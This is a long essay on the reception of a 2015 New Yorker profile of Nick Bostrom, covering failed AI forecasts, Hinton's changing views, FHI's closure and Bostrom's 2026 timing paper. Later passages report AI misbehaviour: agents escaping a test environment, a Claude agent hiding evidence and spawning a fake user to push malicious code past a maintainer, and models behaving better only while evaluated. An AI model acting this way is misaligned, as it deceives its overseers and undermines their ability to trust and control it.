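| Tomaso Poggio, M.I.T., October 2014 | At least twenty years of basic research before a machine can describe an image | Failed |
| Oren Etzioni, 2015 | Nothing "remotely like A.I." in five to ten years | Failed on its plain meaning |
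| Richard Sutton, 2015 | 25% chance of AI by 2030; 10% chance of never | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2015 | AI "no sooner than 2070" | Open, but Hinton has given it up |
| Bostrom's poll | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 | Open |

Within a month, Google cast doubt on Poggio's forecast by announcing a network that could caption photographs with phrases such as "People shopping at an outdoor market". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the system only associated objects with words and didn't understand what it saw. He admitted that human intelligence might be the same thing, and asked how anyone could decide. Nobody has settled that question, but his forecast was about describing images, which ordinary chatbots now do routinely.

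Etzioni's ten years ended in late 2025, and nobody had built a machine equal to people in general. If that was what he meant, he was right, but he had also ruled out anything remotely similar. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, reports that in early 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 got 95 per cent on classic questions about what other people think and feel, up from 40 per cent for GPT-3. Both models had learned language by predicting the next word, and no one had designed them to answer such questions.

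Human-level AI still hasn't clearly arrived. The Remote Labor Index, one relevant test, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5 per cent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. A machine that falls short on more than half of the projects isn't yet a general substitute for people, but Sutton's estimate of a 25 per cent chance by 2030 no longer looks bold. Because it is a probability, the outcome alone won't prove it right or wrong.

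The 2050 figure comes from a small poll by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who invited 549 people in four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies, a response rate of 31 per cent. People at a conference on artificial general intelligence replied at a higher rate, 64 per cent, and typically expected human-level AI sooner. The median across all four groups was 2040. The article's 2050 matches the median for the 29 people who replied from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers. Bostrom thought the experts' medians gave too little weight to later dates.

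The research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in late 2023. Its 2,778 respondents gave a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2060 in the group's 2022 survey. The definitions differ from Bostrom's, and even the 2023 answers came before most of the recent progress.

Khatchadourian's own statement that no programmer had created code that could substantially improve itself is also dated. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Claude is helping to build its successors, which isn't quite a program rewriting itself, let alone an intelligence explosion. But Khatchadourian's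 statement is no longer a reason to think the idea far-fetched.

### Etzioni's survey

In 2016 Etzioni ran his own survey, asking fellows of the AAAI when they thought superintelligence would arrive and giving them four options. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 people replied, or 41 per cent. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to twenty-five years, 67.5 per cent chose more than twenty-five years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni described twenty-five years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and published the result in MIT Technology Review as a sign that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

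Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni hadn't asked about a threat to humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of Bostrom's allies as a sceptic. They wrote that by Etzioni's reasoning, people should ignore climate change. They also suggested another headline for the same data, that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

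They were right about the survey's design. An answer of "more than 25 years" could mean 2045 or the year 3000, and neither date indicates whether the machine would be dangerous. But their own evidence was weaker than they made it sound. More than half of the most cited researchers who answered Bostrom's poll gave at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, but only 29 of those researchers had answered, and "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of extinction. The results of AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* don't fit either side's headline very well. The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent. Nearly half wanted more safety research, and 11 per cent thought there was already too much emphasis on it.

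Etzioni replied that he and his critics agreed on the need for data and that "time will tell". He also apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. The forecasts of the fellows who answered have held up so far, since the ten years ended in 2026 without superintelligence.

In 2015, Etzioni said that the dispute was mostly about time scales. By October 2026, he was arguing with Tegmark about something that had already happened, the escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment that summer. In *Etzioni on AI*, a column for GeekWire, Etzioni (2026) described their debate. They disagreed about whether the escape was a case of rogue AI or of human error, but they agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

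### What Hinton told Bostrom

Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades developing deep learning and was then working for Google, gave the keynote at the Royal Society meeting. As it wound down, Khatchadourian heard him telling Bostrom, in a crowd of researchers, that he didn't expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070", and that he was in the camp that is hopeless. Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton said he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people, and that agencies such as America's National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology.

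Bostrom asked why, then, Hinton was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but admitted that his real reason was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". This reminded Khatchadourian of Robert Oppenheimer, who said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once it works.

As the scientists went for refreshments, Khatchadourian asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared it to asking if a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of "biological hardwiring", but less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. He seemed about to say more but was interrupted.

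Hinton brought up his fear of governments unprompted, but he talked about losing control of the machine only when a reporter asked. A danger fifty-five years away was hardly urgent.

### Hinton after 2023

Hinton left Google in 2023 and, The New York Times reported, warned of danger ahead. He told the paper he had once thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, or more, but no longer did. By October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, he found it plausible that AI would surpass people at almost all intellectual tasks within a decade.

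Hinton's forecast dates changed much more than his reasoning about control. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a lecture in Toronto that November at which he said, almost as he had told Khatchadourian, that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared a human supervisor to a five-year-old in charge of an extremely tough adult. He also admitted that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed it would be good for neural networks to become cleverer than people, which is hard to reconcile with his calling himself hopeless at the Royal Society.

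Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. If Hinton's 2070 forecast fails, however, it will be because AI progressed faster than he expected. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Huang also dismissed as unscientific Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. Hinton answered that nobody would board a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. That is a good argument for caution if the estimate is roughly right, but Huang was questioning the estimate itself. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton giving 10 per cent within twenty years on one occasion and more than 50 per cent on another. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*,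 puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. These figures are informed guesses, and nobody has a way to calculate the true probability.

Poggio's and Etzioni's failed forecasts were about what machines would be able to do. They don't show whether people can control machines, which depends on what the machines try to do. Hinton made the same distinction in Toronto. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks researchers understand their models too well for any large, harmful surprise. Wright replies that the models have repeatedly surprised their makers, for instance by learning to write code.

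Paul Christiano, who helped invent the usual method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, gave the Toronto audience an example of surprising AI behavior. In a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid the evidence and created a second agent, which posed as a user and vouched for the request. The first agent did this to complete a task, and such behavior doesn't require hatred or a wish to survive. People found out, so this isn't an example of a machine beyond control, but Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

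In 2015 Hinton named a mother and baby as the one exception to the rule that the less intelligent don't control the more intelligent. He now hopes that machines will care about people as a mother cares about her baby. Madata.GR's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* (2026), a Greek news report, describes him at the Ai4 conference doubting that companies can keep people dominant over AI and proposing that they give it "maternal instincts".

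Evolution hardwired the maternal instinct, and nobody knows how to do the same in a machine. Hinton has asked whether the instinct would last in a system that could rewrite its own code. That may be a smaller problem than instilling the care in the first place, since a machine that really cared about people would have a reason to leave that part of its code alone, just as a mother who loved her child would refuse a drug that made her indifferent. Hinton and Christiano call training on human ratings a temporary band-aid, because it rewards a model for answers people like, regardless of the model's goals.

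It is also hard to check whether the training has worked. Wright describes a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, in which several models followed their evaluators' wishes more often during the evaluation than after it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* that Hinton takes a similar finding as a sign that AI is conscious. One can worry about the finding without accepting Hinton's conclusion, because a machine that can tell when people are testing it could pass the test without caring about them at all.

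Hinton now wants to slow AI development down. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity, and that people were putting far too little effort into preventing it. In October 2026 he and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record when containment fails. He doesn't want to abandon AI, because he thinks its benefits could be too great. But although he once found the prospect of discovery too sweet, TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off* quotes him as saying that it might have been better never to develop AI.

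## How the article was received and used

Most of the first people to write about the article already knew Bostrom or his ideas. Conn (2015) summarised it in *From The New Yorker* on 17 November for the Future of Life Institute, whose scientific advisory board included Bostrom. Conn highly recommended the article and was pleased that it quoted the institute's Max Tegmark. The summary covers extinction, the Great Filter and how the book grew out of one chapter, but it leaves out Feigenbaum, Etzioni, Lanier and Hinton, so its readers would not have known how much of the article is about disagreement.

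The physicist Steve Hsu, who often ran into Bostrom at conferences, called the article a great profile on his blog. Hsu treats most writing about the future as entertainment but made an exception for Bostrom, whom he considered very smart and careful. He quoted a passage in which Bostrom argues that the distant future may be easier to predict than the near future. If history started again, nobody could say when the industrial revolution would happen, but after a hundred thousand years people would probably have made all the same inventions. Bostrom calls this the Technological Completion Conjecture: unless science and technology effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important capability that technology could possibly give them. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't help much with the control problem, which depends on whether people learn to control a superintelligence before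 they build one.

The person who posted the article on LessWrong, a forum where Bostrom's ideas were familiar, thought it an interesting overview for general readers with little that was new to regulars. They regretted that it named neither LessWrong nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's best-known writer. Yudkowsky appears only as the unnamed "primary founder" of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. The omission makes Bostrom look more solitary than he was. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, writes that the two men often corresponded and later published together.

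Much of the thread was about handshakes, even though these readers cared about the argument more than most. Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom avoids handshakes for fear of illness, but later describes him shaking a few hands at the Royal Society. Commenters discussed whether a rational person would shake hands and then use an antibacterial wipe out of sight, and one suspected the reporter of exaggerating. The two descriptions are consistent, since a person who avoids handshakes may still shake hands occasionally.

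### The Hinton exchange

*Horikoshi among us today* (2015), a blog post published the day Conn's summary appeared, quotes the conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. It compares Hinton to Jiro Horikoshi, who designed Japan's Zero fighter plane. The blogger found the exchange worth quoting despite thinking Bostrom was wrong about superintelligence.

Years later, entries in a competition for short arguments about AI safety drew on the article. One, meant for policymakers, uses Hinton's remarks to show that researchers don't necessarily work on AI because they expect it to do good. Another, meant for any audience, uses his line about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

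The entry for policymakers places these remarks by Hinton at a Royal Society meeting, which makes them sound like part of his keynote. He made them in conversation, the one about less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones to Khatchadourian and the rest to Bostrom. The entry also omits his forecast of "no sooner than 2070", so policymakers could easily think that Hinton had continued his research while expecting the danger soon.

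People know about the exchange because Khatchadourian was standing nearby. It can't have come from Bostrom's book, so it is useful for tracing the article's influence.

### Later uses

By April 2020, the readings folder of a computer science course at the University of Southern California contained a printout of the article with the title "The Philosopher of Doomsday". It was evidently meant for students, but the file doesn't show how many read it.

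How the profile fared with people who judge magazine writing is less clear. The publisher's description of *The Best American Science and Nature Writing 2016*, which covers 2015, doesn't mention the profile. But the description is too short to list most of the contents, so the profile could still be in the anthology.

Wikipedia's article on *Superintelligence* cites the profile for three claims. One is that the book was particularly influential in raising concern about existential risk from AI. Khatchadourian does write that the book had struck a nerve, but that was a magazine writer's judgement less than a year and a half after the book was published. Another is that Peter Singer and Derek Parfit received the book as "a work of importance". That phrase is Khatchadourian's summary, and he quotes neither philosopher. Ough quotes the phrase and writes that Parfit "was said to have" received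 the book that way, so the paraphrase has begun to look like Parfit's own verdict.

Wikipedia's remaining claim is that nobody knows how Bostrom's fable of the sparrows ends, and that he dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle, the sparrow who wants to learn about taming owls before finding one. The profile supports only the first half, because Khatchadourian never mentions Scronkfinkle. Wikipedia also cites the Observer's interview with Bostrom for this claim, and the dedication may come from that.

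Ough borrowed more openly. He quotes Khatchadourian's phrase "a euphoric insight" in his account of the forest clearing, as well as the description of the institute as part physics lab and part college dorm. A footnote on Bostrom's office gives the number of lamps as "A New Yorker-certified 14". Bostrom still uses the article as background, and his website links to it beside his CV as "New Yorker profile (old)".

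### What difference the article made

The article may have made more people aware of the danger from superintelligence, but nobody seems to have measured this. A survey asking people where they first heard of the idea would help, as would evidence that sales of Bostrom's book jumped in late November 2015 with no other obvious cause. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 445* that Bostrom introduced many people to superintelligence and AI risk. Some of them presumably first read about him in The New Yorker, but others had read his book, Tim Urban's explainer or Musk's tweets, so Clark's remark doesn't show how many people the article reached.

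An effect on journalism is easier to find, because a later writer who uses a scene that only Khatchadourian reported must have got it from him, directly or indirectly. Ough's book uses such a scene. The Observer's headline about children playing with a bomb isn't evidence of the same influence, since Bostrom had already used the line in his own book. Ough had also visited the institute in 2015 as a young newspaper reporter, so journalists were taking an interest in Bostrom anyway. Not every later writer relies on the profile. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) links to more than a dozen pages about Bostrom and AI, none of them from The New Yorker. Khatchadourian influenced how some people describe Bostrom, which is a smaller effect than getting them to write about him.

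The best evidence that the article influenced researchers would be someone who changed fields and cited it as a reason. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the introduction to an interview with one of its researchers, the classic arguments led to many career changes and millions of dollars in philanthropic spending. It names Bostrom's book as the fullest version of those arguments. Garfinkel supported more work on AI safety but thought people had invested so much in the arguments without examining them enough first. None of this involves the article. The scientists in the article who had become less sceptical did so before Khatchadourian interviewed them, largely because deep learning had started to work.

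There is no evidence that the article affected funding or policy, and no donor or official is known to have cited it as a reason for a decision. Musk's pledge and the Puerto Rico letter both date from January 2015, before the article came out. Officials were also already listening to Bostrom. Khatchadourian mentions his visit to a presidential commission in Washington, and Ough reports that he briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015, a month before the article was published. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted Toby Ord, another member of the institute, at the UN General Assembly. Ord had published his own book on existential risk the year before.

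Any influence may also not have been the kind Bostrom wanted. Ough raises the possibility that people like Sam Altman, who praised *Superintelligence* in 2015 and now runs OpenAI, would have been less alert to the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. The profile could have had the same effect by making the subject exciting, though nobody has shown that it did.

### The institute after 2015

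When Khatchadourian met him, Bostrom was thinking about expanding the institute. It did expand, and according to Ough it eventually became larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it. The faculty judged success by papers in prestigious journals, while the institute wanted ideas that might improve the world and had donors willing to pay for them.

In late 2020 the university stopped the institute from hiring and restricted its fundraising. Bostrom's colleagues blamed bureaucracy. One administrator jokingly measured work in "Oxfords", where one Oxford was the 308 emails needed to get a small grant into the institute's account after everyone had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a successful forecasting project during the first wave of Covid-19, was offered money to extend it worldwide, but the university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept.

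The institute was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him as a manager who delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024. Bostrom said the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

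Khatchadourian had noticed some of this in a milder form. He mentions that Bostrom could be stubborn about a font or where to put an office plant, and tells a funny story about Bostrom rejecting two logos and designing a black diamond himself. In 2015 these habits were endearing. Carla Cremer, a former scholar at the institute, later told Ough that stubbornness is useful in a philosopher but perhaps not in the head of an institute with difficult politics.

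In 1996 Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropian list that Khatchadourian describes. He apologised for it in 2023. Oxford suspended him over the email, then concluded in August 2023 that he was not a racist. Bostrom told the journalist Tom Ough that the university had said the email had nothing to do with the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute.

Much of the institute's work continues elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI began at the institute, and Ough counts dozens of former staff at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Bostrom now runs a small nonprofit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and says he has had enough of academia.

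### Furnishing the palace

Bostrom told Khatchadourian in St James's Park that describing the pitfalls was more useful than working out "how we are going to furnish the great palace a thousand years from now". In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, about how people might live if superintelligence goes well and they no longer need to work.

Al-Sibai thinks Bostrom has changed his position. Bostrom told Ough that there had been "no fundamental shift" in his thinking, and that the risks had been more urgent when he wrote *Superintelligence*. The profile supports his account, because in 2015 he already thought it would be tragic never to develop machine intelligence fully. He also doesn't seem to think that people have dealt with the danger, since he complains on his website that they spent most of the years since that book "on the couch munching potato chips".

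Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is a bigger departure. He argues that developing superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure diseases and ageing, so delay means more deaths even if it also makes the machine safer.

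The simplest version of the argument assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it gives people a longer life expectancy than never having it when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

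Bostrom then asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research. Suppose the death rate is m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, and the risk of disaster starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no wait if the answer is negative. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives about nine years if the risk falls by a tenth each year, and about four if it halves each year. If it falls by only a hundredth each year, the formula favours launching immediately, because too many people would die while waiting for very little extra safety. In the nine-year case, the launch would still have a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone.

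This simple model overstates how many people would die during the wait, at least for the first few years. Its death rate is 2.5 per cent a year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to less than 1 per cent of the world's population a year. With a more realistic death rate, the best waiting time would be longer.

Bostrom sums up the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly until a superintelligence is nearly ready, then perhaps pausing for months or a few years to test it. He worries that an earlier or badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that the analysis omits other important factors.

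In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who had compared *Superintelligence* to *Silent Spring*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström leaves out the pause at the end, but Bostrom does want to hurry until then, and under his model, risks that most people would find horrifying are acceptable.

The 2026 paper's most important omission is future people, who account for the enormous numbers in the 2015 profile's calculation. Bostrom acknowledges that counting them could make even a very long delay worthwhile if the delay made extinction less likely.
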